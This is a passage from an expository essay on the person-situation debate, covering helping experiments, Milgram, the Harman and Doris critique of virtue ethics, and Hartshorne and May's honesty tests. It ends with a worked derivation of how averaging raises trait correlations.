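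A better test would vary how much the errand matters and keep the hurry the same. Batson and several colleagues ran such an experiment in 1978 and found that hurry reduced helping mainly when participants believed the researcher badly needed them. This result supports the conflict reading, although the study was another small one. It also means that the students were weighing the errand against helping, at least roughly, and that being late did not simply remove their concern.

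Neither explanation requires that a student's values changed between one building and the next. A student who didn't see a need had no occasion to act on his concern for people in need, and one who was torn had two concerns and followed one of them. The conflict explanation does imply that the torn student's concern for a stranger was weaker than he might have claimed, since a few minutes of somebody else's time could outweigh it. But he might have ranked his values that way for years.

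In *Swimming Upstream against the Fundamental Attribution Error*, Pietromonaco and Nisbett (1982) had people read about the seminary study and then predict who would help in similar situations. The readers generalised only weakly from the study's finding about the effect of hurry. The assumption that people act from fixed values may persist partly because even people who have just read evidence against it make little use of that evidence.

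### Dimes, baking and lawnmowers

Being late is some reason not to stop, but other experiments tested influences that nobody would offer as a reason, such as a coin, a smell or a noise. Philosophers such as John Doris and Gilbert Harman use these experiments to argue that broad character traits do not exist. The blog post *morals and mood* (2017) summarises the argument as the claim that a generous person should not need a pleasant smell to be generous. Researchers have since given language models moral distractors comparable to those in the human experiments.

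Alice Isen and Paula Levin published the best known of these experiments in 1972. They left a dime in the coin return of some public telephones and watched people who checked the slot after making a call. Soon after, a woman walking ahead of the caller dropped a folder of papers. According to the abstract of a follow-up study, *The Facilitation of Anonymous Helpfulness by a Fortuitous Pleasant Event* (1975), 88 per cent of those who found a dime helped her pick them up, compared with 4 per cent of those who did not.

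These percentages correspond to 14 of 16 people and 1 of 25. Even with only 41 people, chance could hardly explain so wide a gap. The intervals are 64 to 97 per cent and 1 to 20 per cent. Webber misreports the results, giving 96 per cent for the people who found a dime and 13 per cent for the rest. These appear to be the shares who did *not* help, each attached to the wrong group, since 24 of the 25 people without a dime and 2 of the 16 with one did not help.

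Webber notes that repetitions produced "wildly differing results", even though a result this large ought to be easy to repeat. Levin and Isen reported in 1975 that people who had found a dime were also more likely to post an apparently lost letter. Weyant and Clark repeated this study a year later and found no difference. FORRT's *Further Studies on the Effect of Feeling Good on Helping*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists theirs as the only recorded replication and marks it as failed. Two field experiments in *Feeling Good and Helping* also failed to support a link between an unearned reward and helpfulness when the person who gave the reward had no apparent connection to the person who wanted help. Textbooks can leave these failures out. LibreTexts' *The Role of Affect*, for example, presents finding a coin as one of several trivial events that are enough to make people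 helpful.

Some related results make it plausible that good moods have at least a modest effect. Webber mentions findings that people answer survey questions more readily and tip waiters more in sunny weather. He also describes an experiment in which people who had just received a cookie became more willing to help somebody with a task, but no more willing to hinder somebody. If the cookie had just made them more compliant, they should have become more willing to do both. They seem to have become more willing to be kind, which suggests that the mood acted on a concern they already had.

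Robert Baron's 1997 study tested whether passers-by in a shopping mall would do a stranger a small favour, such as changing a dollar bill. People near pleasant smells, such as baking, helped considerably more often than people in places without them. A weakness of the design is that the passers-by chose where to walk. Someone strolling past a bakery may have more time than someone on the way to buy printer paper, or may have change in hand, and either would make a difference regardless of the smell. Fewer researchers have repeated this study than the telephone study. The textbook also cites experiments with perfume, which are consistent with Baron's result but do not test whether it would recur under the same conditions.

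In Kenneth Mathews and Lance Canon's 1975 noise experiment, a man dropped some books near a passer-by. When he had a cast on his arm, 80 per cent of people helped him at normal noise levels, and 15 per cent helped while a loud lawnmower was running. Without the cast, the figures were 20 and 10 per cent. So the cast made people four times as likely to help in quiet conditions but hardly mattered in noisy ones. The noise seems to have kept people from noticing the cast or thinking about what it meant, just as hurry seems to have kept some of the seminarians from seeing a man in need. People may also have wanted to get away from the lawnmower, but that would not explain why the noise made so little difference when there was no cast. This study has also been closely repeated less often than the telephone study, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

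Webber's main objection, which would hold even if all these results were solid, is that the favours were trivial too. Hardly anyone thinks being a good person depends on picking up a stranger's papers, and when only one in 25 people does so without first finding a coin, leaving them on the floor is normal and no sign of bad character. According to Webber, nobody had shown that such small influences change how people respond to someone in serious distress.

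Neither the seminary study nor another well-known experiment that Webber describes fills that gap. In the seminary study, the man in the alley might have been seriously ill, but the students who passed him had somebody waiting for them, which is not a trivial influence. In the other experiment, participants heard a crash from the next room and a woman crying out that something had fallen on her foot. Seventy per cent of those who were alone offered help, against 7 per cent of those sitting with a stranger who looked up and then went back to his questionnaire. The need was urgent, and the effect was larger than that of hurry. But another person's calm is some evidence, in this case misleading, that nothing serious has happened, so it is not trivial in the way a dime is. A participant who trusted it could have stayed in his chair and still cared about injured people as much as ever.

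## The philosophers' case against character traits

In the late 1990s two American philosophers, Gilbert Harman and John Doris, used the experiments on obedience, hurry and dropped papers to criticise virtue ethics, one of the main schools of moral philosophy. Virtue ethics centres on a person's character, while rival schools centre on duties or consequences. It goes back to Aristotle and revived after Elizabeth Anscombe's essay "Modern Moral Philosophy" appeared in 1958. Harman and Doris argued that it relies on a kind of character that most people do not have. Their position is a form of situationism, the view that situations explain most of what people do and broad traits explain little.

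### The argument in steps

For Aristotle, a virtue is a settled disposition to act, feel and judge well. Doris (1998), in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, points out that Aristotle called good character "firm and unchangeable" and held that good people never behave viciously, even in misfortune. On this view, a compassionate woman shows compassion to strangers as well as friends, and when she is late as well as when she has time. Her compassion is a global trait, one that would show itself across many different kinds of situation. The argument against virtue ethics then runs as follows:

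1. Virtue ethics requires that people have global traits such as honesty and compassion, or could at least acquire them.
2. If such traits were common, most people would behave consistently across the situations that call for them.
3. Experiments show that most people do not.
4. So global traits are rare or absent, and virtue ethics rests on a mistaken psychology.

The premises support "rare" better than "absent", because a finding about most people leaves room for exceptions.

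Alfano (2013), in *Identifying and Defending the Hard Core of Virtue Ethics*, explains why the experiments show more than the familiar fact that temptation leads people astray. A temptation is a reason, though a bad one, to do what you ought not to do, whereas an empty payphone coin slot is no reason at all. If a woman's willingness to help depends on whether the slot is empty, her generosity is not the trait that virtue ethics describes, which is supposed to respond to other people's needs.

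Much of the dispute depends on which of two things "consistently" means. It can mean behaving well nearly every time. By that standard, the experiments are good evidence against consistency, and testing each person once is enough. Most men in Milgram's standard version went to 450 volts, so most of them lacked compassion strong enough to withstand a scientist's orders (leaving aside those who doubted the shocks). But "consistently" can also mean cross-situational consistency, which neither Milgram's experiments nor the seminary study could measure. To show that people lack it, situationists need studies that follow the same people through several situations, such as the honesty tests on schoolchildren that Doris also cites.

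### Harman and the fundamental attribution error

Harman's claims about character traits became more cautious. *Vindicating virtue* (Croom, 2014) quotes him as writing in 1999 that "there is no empirical basis for the existence of character traits", and a year later that we need to "abandon all talk of virtue and character". In *Skepticism about Character Traits*, Harman (2009) says he no longer thinks, if he ever did, that psychology demonstrates that there are no traits. He says it should undermine our confidence that they obviously exist.

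Harman explains why character traits seem obvious by appealing to what psychologists call the "fundamental attribution error", a tendency to explain what people do by their character while overlooking their situation. Someone who saw a seminary student walk past a groaning man would probably think the student callous, not knowing that an assistant had just told him he was late. If we regularly make this mistake, we will seem to see character everywhere, whether or not it is there. Harman compares our confidence in traits to that of psychotherapists who believe in their own method because of their experience with patients.

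People seem to make a similar mistake about themselves. Milgram asked respondents how far they would go if they had to give the shocks. On average they said about 150 volts, and according to Doris, none thought they would go beyond 300.

Harman also worried about the error for a practical reason. He cited the political theorist Russell Hardin, who explained the wars in the former Yugoslavia partly by competition between coalitions for limited resources. Observers who blame ethnic hatred may conclude that nothing can be done, when looking at the situation might show them how to end the fighting.

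However, people may see too much character in others even if character traits exist, just as a father may overestimate how closely his children resemble him even if they do resemble him. The error itself is also disputed. Clarke argues in *The fundamental attribution error and Harman's case against character traits* that there are good reasons to doubt that the laboratory effects pervade everyday judgments of people, and that the effects can be explained without the fundamental attribution error. Harman replies to others who question the error that even they accept that observers often infer traits from inadequate evidence.

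The weakest part of Harman's case is his treatment of personality psychology, which he describes as the study of what ordinary people believe about character. Personality psychologists also compare people's scores on trait measures with their behaviour. Alfano reports that the correlations are typically at most about 0.3. These correlations are low, but they are some evidence for traits of some kind because they involve behaviour, not just beliefs about it. Harman's 1999 claim therefore goes too far, though his more cautious one still stands.

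### Doris and local traits

Doris accepts that people have lasting dispositions. He holds that differences in behaviour across a population are due more to situations than to differences between people, that the evidence does not support global traits, and that one person commonly has both good and bad dispositions. He allows that people may behave in the same way when much the same situation recurs, so a person can have local traits, each tied to one kind of situation. For example, a man might reliably help someone who drops papers when he has just found a dime in a coin slot, but reliably not help when the slot is empty.

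These local traits can be very narrow. Alfano describes Doris as inclined to distinguish courage under rifle fire from courage under artillery fire. A person's local traits can also be a mix of good and bad. One of Doris's examples is Eduard Wirths, a war criminal who served as a doctor at Auschwitz. Before his posting there, he had secretly treated Jewish patients after the law forbade it. Many virtue ethicists expect virtues to occur together, so that a generous person is more likely to be compassionate than callous. Doris thinks this expectation is as poorly supported as the belief in global traits.

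The famous experiments do not establish local traits either. Isen and Levin observed each caller only once, so their results show what people tend to do after finding a dime, but not whether any one of them would do it again next week. Doris's positive theory needs evidence that local traits are stable over time, which requires observing the same people repeatedly.

Doris's claim about differences across a population is also compatible with people having a good deal of character, since a situation can change everybody's behaviour without changing how they rank relative to one another, as hurry did with the five imaginary helpers. Doris notes that his claims are separate. The disposition to escape severe pain, for example, is robust, but nearly everyone has it, so it does little to distinguish one person from another.

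### Was virtue always supposed to be rare?

Many defenders of virtue ethics answer that they expected the experiments' results. Michael DePaul argues that the results would not much concern Plato, who would have largely predicted them. On this view, virtue comes late, after a lifetime of effort, and the minority who refused to go on in Milgram's laboratory may have included a few people who had achieved it.

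This is a good reply to anyone who says that the experiments prove virtue impossible, but it creates problems for virtue ethics. Doris observes that much of the theory's recent popularity comes from its promise of a realistic account of how people develop and why they act. Virtues explain little of what people do if hardly anyone has them. Alfano adds that the theory is supposed to offer almost everyone something, at least the ability to act reliably as a virtuous person would. Badhwar, in *Reasoning about Wrong Reasons, No Reasons, and Reasons of Virtue*, says that virtue ethics in Aristotle's tradition must base its requirements on human nature, which makes it awkward to defend the theory with an ideal that nobody reaches.

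A defender can still say the ideal is useful to aim at. Doris answers with an example from the philosopher Michael Smith, about a man who has just lost a hard game of squash. His ideal self would shake hands with the winner, but if he tries to do the same, he will probably hit the winner with his racket, so he had better smile and leave. Imitating a perfect person can therefore be a bad idea for an imperfect one. It would be safer to ask what the perfect person would *advise*, and a good adviser would need to know a lot about situations.

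Some evidence suggests that unusually good people exist. Alfano cites a study by Jeremy Frimer and colleagues, who interviewed 25 winners of a national award for volunteering and 25 otherwise similar people. The winners were better at uniting their own interests with those of their communities. But an interview cannot show how the winners would have behaved in Milgram's laboratory.

Philosophers who reply that virtue is rare concede most of what matters to whether human values are stable. The steadiness of a few exceptionally virtuous people is not evidence about ordinary people, so it can't support a comparison between ordinary people and anything else.

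### Whose description of the situation?

Gopal Sreenivasan and Rachana Kamtekar object that the experimenters decided what counted as honest or compassionate without asking how the participants saw it. In *Errors about errors*, Sreenivasan (2002) adds that some of the behaviour is only marginally relevant to the trait, and that the tests ignore whether a response was justified. *Virtue Ethics and Moral Psychology*, Upton's (2009) survey of the debate, gives Sreenivasan's examples from the tests on schoolchildren. A boy who pockets loose change may not think of it as stealing, and a boy who lies about it may be protecting a friend.

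Kamtekar makes a similar point about helping. A person who helped on every possible occasion would have to give up all her own projects, and would even have to abandon one needy person whenever another came along. So failing to help on a given occasion need not count against a person's compassion. According to Upton, Kamtekar also notes that the experimenters do not report how participants felt about what they did.

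This objection is right about method, but if a defender of traits may redescribe the situation after every failure, no behaviour could ever count against a trait. Researchers could test the objection by asking people beforehand which situations they consider alike, and then checking whether they behave more consistently across those situations than across situations grouped by an experimenter.

Doris replies that the situation also affects how people see it. Some of the hurried seminary students apparently did not realise that the man in the doorway might need help. If compassion includes noticing who needs it, theirs failed, even if they saw no occasion for it. This seems a fair defence of situationism, though it counts only against a compassion that is supposed to work under nearly all conditions.

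The objection that the tests were trivial applies to picking up dropped papers but hardly to giving electric shocks. Alfano also points to ultimatum games, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. Researchers found no significant difference in play between stakes of $10 and $100. This is weak evidence that small favours predict large ones, because it compares group averages and because dividing $100 is very different from deciding whether to hurt somebody.

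Philosophers also disagree about which features of the situation may vary. In a later paper, Sreenivasan says that a person with a trait such as courage must show it across different kinds of danger, with other features held constant. Alfano tests this with two imaginary men. Romo would rescue a stranger from an oncoming train, a charging bull or a man with a knife, but only when he is in a good mood, and Schlomo would do so only when he is not. Each responds to all three dangers alike if his mood stays the same, so both are courageous by Sreenivasan's definition, although in any given mood they would do opposite things. Alfano concludes that a courageous person must respond to the fact that somebody is in danger, whatever their own mood.

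He is surely right that neither man has the virtue of courage. But both are highly stable, since an observer who knew their moods could predict every rescue.

### Can a single test disprove a disposition?

Sreenivasan also argues that an experiment that tests each person only once cannot show that anyone lacks a trait. He would accept only studies that follow the same people through different conditions over days, months or years.

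Alfano replies that some virtues, which he calls high-fidelity, demand near-perfect consistency. A husband who turns down 80 per cent of his opportunities to cheat is not faithful. One good act is therefore weak evidence of such a virtue, while one lapse is strong evidence against it, just as one head is weak evidence that a coin has two heads but one tail proves that it does not. Low-fidelity virtues, such as generosity, only require someone to do better than most, so a generous person may often walk past a collecting tin without giving.

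This distinction affects how much a single lapse should count against a trait. Suppose that an honest person would cheat on one occasion in 100 and an average person on 40. If an observer thinks Tom is equally likely to be honest or average, seeing him cheat once should lower the probability that he is honest from 50 per cent to about 2 per cent. Suppose instead that a helpful person stops for strangers on 60 occasions in 100 and an average person on 40. Seeing Tom fail to stop once should lower the probability that he is helpful only from 50 per cent to 40 per cent.

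Most of the situationists' best-known experiments are about helping, which weakens their case because Alfano himself classifies that kind of kindness as a low-fidelity virtue. A student who hurried past the man in the alley may still have been more helpful than most people over the year. Milgram's experiment is the strongest exception. We expect a decent person to refuse every time to torture somebody, so going to 450 volts even once is serious evidence against a participant's decency, provided he believed the shocks were real.

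Doris accepts that averages over many observations can reveal broad trends in a person's behavior, but he denies that such trends are enough for virtue, because we want to know what a virtuous person will do in a particular, difficult case. This standard is demanding, but it follows from what Aristotle's followers say about virtue. People who don't meet it may still have traits in a weaker sense.

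### Competing motives and weakness of will

Defenders of character traits also argue that the situationists misunderstand what a trait is. Joel Kupperman, in *The Indispensability of Character* (2001), calls the view of character as entirely invariant behaviour a "soft target". For Webber, a trait is a disposition to feel an inclination of a certain strength when a certain feature is present. A situation may trigger several inclinations at once, and the person acts on the strongest. A participant in Milgram's experiment could feel a steady concern for the learner but still obey the scientist because their inclination to defer was stronger.

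Aristotle's account of character includes people like the obedient participants, who did the wrong thing but were distressed by it. In his account, a virtuous person does the right thing without a struggle, a self-controlled person struggles but does it anyway, a weak-willed person struggles and does the wrong thing, and a vicious person does the wrong thing wholeheartedly. Christine Swanton, whom Alfano discusses, takes the participants' distress as a sign of incomplete virtue. A vicious person would have had no reason to feel it.

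Alfano objects that a general trait of obedience cannot explain Milgram's results. Obedience fell as the learner came nearer, although shocking him from another room was just as cruel, and it fell when the scientist gave his orders by telephone. Webber could answer that people feel more concern for a victim who is near and less deference to an authority who is absent. But anyone who can freely adjust the strength of concern and deference can explain any result after the fact.

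Webber's theory makes a testable prediction. If we know how strongly a person responds to each of several features of a situation, we should be able to predict what she will do in a new situation that combines them. Doris's local traits give no such prediction, because a new combination might involve a trait nobody has seen before. Webber admits that the obvious test, following a few people closely for a long time without their knowledge, would be impractical and unethical. He relies instead on experiments about a "culture of honour" among men from the American South. These experiments compare groups from different regions, so they cannot show that an individual's inclinations keep their strength from one situation to another.

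### Stable traits that are not virtues

Romo's mood-dependent courage resembles the kind of trait Christian Miller believes most people have. In 2003 Miller proposed that a person's beliefs, feelings and motives about certain kinds of situation form a network that can work as a global trait, and that people may have virtues to varying degrees. By 2009, according to Upton, he was arguing from research on mood that many people have "global helping traits". These traits can be used to predict helping in many kinds of situation, but they depend on the person's mood. Compassion should not depend on mood, so these traits are not virtues. They are hardly vices either, since they often lead people to help. Miller later called such dispositions "mixed traits".

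Of all the replies, this one fits the experiments best, because it allows for people behaving better or worse under influences that ought not to matter without treating their behaviour as chaotic. It is also the most damaging to virtue ethics, because on this view the virtues are uncommon. The evidence for it has familiar weaknesses, however. Some studies of mood and helping, including the lost-letter experiment, failed to replicate, and comparing a cheerful group with a gloomy one does not show whether each member has a lasting trait.

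Doris could call Miller's traits local traits tied to moods instead of places. But Miller expects a man who helps people at the shopping centre when he is in a good mood to do the same at work, while Doris would not count on it. Only repeated observations of the same people can settle who is right.

### Where Doris and Alfano ended up

Doris advised people to spend less effort on strengthening their character and more on choosing their situations. In his example, a colleague with whom you have long flirted invites you to dinner while your spouse is away. You would go if you trusted your character, but the lesson he draws from Milgram is to decline by telephone, because you cannot be sure what you will do after the wine. His 2002 book *Lack of Character* argues for local traits at length.

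Alfano moved further towards compromise. He accepts that situations also have limited power to predict behaviour, with a typical correlation of about 0.4, and warns against assuming that they explain everything that traits don't. Some of the remaining variation comes from particular people reacting differently to particular situations, and some is chance. He suggests arranging the world so that people behave as if they were virtuous, which he calls "factitious virtue".

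One of Alfano's examples is an office where people paid for their drinks through an honesty box. They paid 2.76 times as much per drink in weeks when a picture of human eyes hung above the box. But two meta-analyses that Stefanie Northover and colleagues published in 2017 found that such pictures did not make people more generous. Honesty in paying is somewhat different from generosity, but the example is still weak evidence for redesigning offices.

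In *Character as Moral Fiction*, Alfano argues that calling people virtuous can help to make them so. Children study more when adults call them hard-working, and adults give more when they are told they are generous. On this account, virtue depends on social reinforcement, so a person's good conduct may last for decades and still lapse when the people around them stop expecting it.

### From behaviour to values

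None of this yet shows that human values are unstable. The numbered argument is about traits and behaviour, and to reach values it needs another premise:

5. When a person's behaviour changes with the situation, what the person values changes with it.

Doris's dinner example presupposes that people's values are steadier than their conduct, or at least often are. The person who declines the invitation is sure that he values fidelity but doubts that he would act on it at a candlelit dinner. If his values were only as steady as his conduct, he would have no settled aim that gave him a reason to avoid the dinner.

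Defining a person's values as whatever their behaviour promotes at the time would make the premise true by definition, but it would also rule out weakness of will, because nobody could ever act against their values. Milgram's trembling participants would have stopped caring about the learner while they pressed the switches. Later regret would also be hard to understand, since the person would have done what they valued.

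The premise could instead be the causal claim that values control behaviour so reliably that a change in behaviour is good evidence of a change in values. Situationists are badly placed to make this claim. If a dime or a few minutes' delay can determine whether people help, then whether they help is weak evidence of how much they value other people's welfare. Stronger evidence that situations control behaviour therefore weakens the inference from unstable behaviour to unstable values.

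Situations may still change values for a while. The man at dinner might value fidelity and act against it, or he might care little about it for an hour, and his behaviour would be the same in both cases. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to measure what people treat as important during the situation as well as before and after it, which none of the famous experiments did.

Some attitudes close to values may also be steadier than the traits in this debate. Upton reports that Jesse Prinz, who defends Harman and Doris against most of their critics, still thinks there is good evidence that political attitudes produce consistent behaviour across situations. Doris himself gave values a central place in *Talking to Our Selves* (2015). He argued that people direct their own lives when their conduct expresses what they value, even though they often misunderstand why they act.

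Stable values don't guarantee good conduct either. Doris imagines an epitaph for someone whose virtue lay entirely in how he saw the world: "his ethical perceptions were unfailingly admirable, although he behaved only averagely".

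## Honesty tests on schoolchildren and the effect of averaging

The experiments on obedience, hurry and dimes observed each person only once, so they could not show whether someone who behaves well in one situation tends to behave well in another. Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May had already studied this question in the 1920s, when they gave about 11,000 American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie or steal. Many of the children had several different opportunities, and those who cheated on one kind of test were only slightly more likely than the rest to cheat on another. Doris and other situationists rely heavily on this result, but the children's behavior looks much more consistent when the tests are averaged.

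### How the tests worked

Hartshorne and May ran the Character Education Inquiry at Teachers College, Columbia University, and published the first of its three volumes, *Studies in Deceit*, in 1928. Most of the children were between 8 and 16. The researchers needed situations in which a child could cheat and feel safe, although an adult could find out later. Their tests included these:

- **Copying:** Children took a written test, and the researchers secretly recorded their answers. They then gave the papers back with an answer key, so that the children could mark their own work. Any altered answer gave a child away.
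- **Peeping:** Children had to put marks inside small circles with their eyes shut. Hardly anybody can do this well without looking, so a very high score meant that the child had peeped.
- **Exaggerating:** An examiner watched children practise exercises such as pull-ups or squeezing a grip meter, then let them do the real attempt alone and report their own results.
- **Lying:** A questionnaire asked about conduct that is admirable but rare, such as always obeying one's parents cheerfully. A child who claimed a great many of these virtues was probably not telling the truth.
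- **Stealing:** Each child received a box of puzzles that also contained a dime. The researchers knew which box each child had, and could check whether the dime came back.

The average correlation between one kind of test and another was about 0.23. If honesty scores follow a bell curve and we pick two children at random, the child who was more honest on one test would also be more honest on another kind of test about 57% of the time, which is only slightly better than chance.

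Results on tests that closely resembled each other correlated far more strongly. Copying from an answer key on a general-information test correlated at about 0.79 with copying from a key on a parallel test months later. Hartshorne and May concluded that children learn separate habits for separate situations and that honesty is not a single trait. In the terms of the later debate, they found high temporal stability and low cross-situational consistency.

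The low average has other possible causes too. A girl who knew every answer on the copying test had no reason to change any, so she counted as honest even if she would have cheated when she needed to. A boy might have left the dime in the box because he didn't notice it. Each test was therefore a poor measure of even the narrow habit it was meant to detect, and poor measures correlate weakly even if the children are consistent.

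*Studies in the organization of character* (Hartshorne, Maller and colleagues, 1930) followed two volumes on measuring such behaviour and finding its causes, and examined how far a child's separate tendencies form a whole. Psychologists have reanalysed the honesty data several times since. In 1963, Roger Burton concentrated on the more reliable tests and thought they showed a modest general tendency to be honest or dishonest.

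### Mischel's ceiling

Walter Mischel used such results as part of a general case against broad traits in his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*. He called a correlation between 0.20 and 0.30 a "personality coefficient" and wrote that researchers kept finding correlations of this size whenever they compared a personality questionnaire with something other than another questionnaire (quoted in Funder, 2009, *Persons, behaviors and situations*). Richard Nisbett later raised the upper limit to 0.40.

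Hartshorne and May's 0.23 supports the claim that behaviour in one situation predicts behaviour in a different situation at no more than about 0.30. People often confuse this with the claim that a trait questionnaire predicts behaviour no better than that. The 0.23 doesn't depend on whether children describe themselves accurately, so flaws in questionnaires can't explain it.

Mischel made exceptions for intellectual abilities and styles of thinking, in which he accepted that people are probably consistent. He also acknowledged that questionnaires often correlate much more highly with each other than with behaviour. This matters for human values because researchers usually measure them by questionnaire. High correlations between people's answers at different times would not conflict with his claims about behaviour.

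W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, a chapter from a textbook by the personality psychologist David Funder, sets out the situationist argument in three steps. The first is that personality predicts behaviour only up to a low limit. The second is that situations therefore matter more than traits, and the third is that people who explain one another's behaviour by character are therefore mostly wrong. But the low limit for traits does not show that situations are powerful. As Alfano warned, situations need not explain everything that traits don't, so their effect has to be measured separately.

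### Putting situations on the same scale

Funder and his colleague Daniel Ozer made that measurement in 1983 for some of social psychology's most famous experiments by converting the results into correlations. Personality research reports correlations, but these experiments usually report percentages or averages for each condition, so the two are hard to compare directly.

The basic method is to treat the situation as a score. Take two of Milgram's conditions. In one, participants could hear the learner through the wall, and in the other they had to hold his hand on the shock plate. Give each participant a 1 for the situation if the learner was in the next room and a 0 if he was within reach. Then give each participant a 1 for behaviour if he went to 450 volts and a 0 if he refused. The ordinary correlation formula now applies. For two groups of equal size it reduces to the following, where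 *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares who obeyed in each group and *p* is the share who obeyed overall:

$$r = \frac{p_1-p_2}{2\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \frac{0.625-0.30}{2\sqrt{0.4625 \times 0.5375}} \approx 0.33$$

A *t* statistic compares the difference between two averages with the variation expected by chance. When a study reports only *t*, the correlation is *r* = *t*/√(*t*² + *df*), where *df* is the number of participants minus two.

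Funder and Ozer obtained these figures:

| What the experimenters varied | What they measured | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for telling someone that a dull task was interesting | Change of attitude | −0.36 |
| Hurry (the seminary study) | Helping | −0.39 |
| Number of bystanders | Helping | −0.38 |
| Isolation of the learner (Milgram) | Obedience | 0.42 |
| Nearness of the experimenter (Milgram) | Obedience | 0.36 |

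All of them are close to 0.40, which situationists had called a low limit for traits. On this scale, then, some of the classic demonstrations of the power of situations were no stronger than the supposedly negligible trait correlations.

The exact figures depend on the researcher's choices, such as how to score obedience. If we score Milgram's participants only on whether they went all the way to the maximum shock, the four degrees of distance from the learner (26, 25, 16 and 12 obedient participants out of 40 at each distance) give a correlation of 0.29 instead of 0.42. Funder and Ozer presumably used the highest shock each participant gave, which contains more information. But for the difference between the standard version and the one in which the experimenter left the room, yes-or-no scoring gives 0.43, somewhat more than the 0.36 in the table.

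The choice of conditions matters even more. In one of Milgram's conditions, where somebody else pressed the switches, 37 of 40 participants continued. In two others, where continuing meant defying the experimenter, none of the 40 participants in total did. Comparing these groups gives a correlation of 0.93 between condition and continuing. An experimenter can make a situation's effect nearly as large or small as they like by choosing more or less extreme conditions, while a personality researcher has to work with the range of people who turn up.

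Not all the classic studies yield a correlation of 0.40. In Isen and Levin's study, 14 of the 16 people who found a dime helped, compared with 1 of the 25 who didn't, which is a correlation of 0.85. But other researchers had trouble repeating related findings, and the broader literature suggests a much smaller effect. According to W. W. Norton, a large 2003 review by Richard and colleagues found a correlation of 0.26 between good mood and helping. The review's average for all situational effects in social psychology was 0.21, and about two thirds of experiments fell between 0.06 and 0.36.

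In *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, Funder and Ozer (2019) now warn that a correlation of 0.40 or more is likely to be a gross overestimate that large samples and replications will rarely confirm. The warning applies to their own table, since the seminary study had only 40 participants, and equally to any claim that a trait predicts behaviour at 0.40.

### Is 0.40 small?

Funder also replies that a correlation of 0.40 is not small. The correlation between a weather station's height above sea level and its average temperature is only −0.34, even though it is well known that higher places tend to be colder. His textbook says that a trait score that correlates at 0.40 with behaviour predicts it correctly 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

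The 70 per cent comes from a display that the psychologists Robert Rosenthal and Donald Rubin introduced in 1982. It assumes that both the prediction and the behaviour have two equally common outcomes, and adds half the correlation to 50 per cent. But most trait scores vary by degree. If the trait and the behaviour both follow a bell curve and we split each at the middle, a correlation of 0.40 gives correct predictions only 63 per cent of the time. An employer with hundreds of applicants could still find that useful, although a parent would not learn much from it about what one child will do tomorrow.

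Funder cites an argument by Stephan Ahadi and Ed Diener that correlations of about this size are close to the maximum when behaviour has many causes. For example, if six independent and equally strong causes completely determined an act, each would correlate with it at 1/√6, or about 0.41. We should therefore expect a low correlation between honesty and one act of cheating if the child's fear of getting caught, her need for a good mark and her neighbour's example also affect whether she cheats.

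So Funder and Ozer's conversions show that weak effects of traits don't imply strong effects of situations. But if honesty on one test correlates with honesty on another at 0.23, behaviour still shows little consistency across the tests, however large or small the effects of situations are.

### Epstein and the derivation of the averaging effect

Seymour Epstein, a psychologist at the University of Massachusetts, addressed consistency directly in 1979. He thought both sides of the debate had been looking at single acts, which nobody should expect to predict well. Funder compares the problem to high-school students measuring a distance with metre sticks. They sometimes put the sticks too far apart and sometimes too close together, but on average the errors tend to cancel out.

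In four studies, Epstein collected daily records of people's feelings and behaviour over several weeks. Some came from the participants and others from observers or objective measurements. He compared single days with each other, then averages of a few days, and finally the average of all the odd days with the average of all the even days. Correlations between single days were often below 0.30, but those between the odd-day and even-day averages were commonly above 0.80.

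Simple algebra shows why averaging has this effect. Suppose that children take *k* tests, and put each test on a scale where its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 1. Suppose also that any two tests correlate at *r*. If we add up a child's scores, the variance of the total contains *k* variances of 1. It also contains *k*(*k* − 1) covariances, because each test varies together with each of the others, and on this scale every covariance equals *r*:

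$$\text{variance of the total} = k + k(k-1)r = k\,[1+(k-1)r]$$

Now give the same children *k* further tests and add those up as well. Each of the *k* tests in one set covaries with each of the *k* in the other, so the covariance between the two totals is *k*²*r*. To get the correlation, divide this by the product of the two standard deviations. Both totals have the same variance, so the product is simply that variance:

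$$r_k = \frac{k^2 r}{k\,[1+(k-1)r]} = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

Averages are totals divided by *k*, and changing the scale does not affect a correlation, so the formula holds for averages too. Psychologists know it as the Spearman–Brown formula. For Hartshorne and May's tests, with *r* = 0.23 and *k* = 9, it gives

$$r_9 = \frac{9 \times 0.23}{1 + 8 \times 0.23} = \frac{2.07}{2.84} \approx 0.73$$

The children who seem inconsistent from one test to the next would rank in a fairly similar order on two different sets of nine tests if their scores within each set were averaged. If two children were picked at random, the one with the higher average on the first set would also have the higher average on the second about three times out of four. Each single test reflects a little of a child's general honesty and a great deal that is specific to the test or due to chance. Averaging preserves the effect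 of general honesty, while the other influences tend to cancel out.

The Character Education Inquiry's second volume gives some evidence that such averages measure something real. It included five tests of helpfulness, such as whether a child would give away items from a pencil case to children who had none. Any two of these tests correlated at only about 0.20. But Philippe Rushton and two colleagues pointed out in 1983 that when researchers combined all five, the total correlated at 0.61 with the child's reputation for helpfulness among teachers and classmates. Reputations can be unfair, and a teacher may think well of a polite child in every respect, but a total made of pure noise would not have correlated with reputation.

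### What an average cannot predict

Someone who has a child's average on nine tests may want to know what the child will do on the tenth. This is a different calculation, because the tenth test is a single act, with all its noise. The total of the nine has a covariance of *kr* with the new test. Its standard deviation is the square root of the variance derived above, and the new test has a standard deviation of 1. The correlation is therefore

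$$\frac{kr}{\sqrt{k\,[1+(k-1)r]}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1+(k-1)r}{k}}}$$

With nine tests and *r* = 0.23, this comes to 0.41. As *k* grows, the fraction under the root approaches *r*, so the expression approaches *r*/√*r* = √*r*, which is about 0.48 for these tests.

| Tests in the average | Correlation with another average of the same length | Correlation with one new test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
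| 4 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| 9 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| 25 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.48 |

After a hundred tests, we would know almost exactly where a child stands among her classmates in general honesty, but we could predict whether she cheats on the next new kind of test only slightly better than after 25. The square of the limiting correlation is 0.23, so on these assumptions even perfect knowledge of a child's general honesty would account for only 23 per cent of the variation in a single test. This share equals the low correlation that Hartshorne and May reported.

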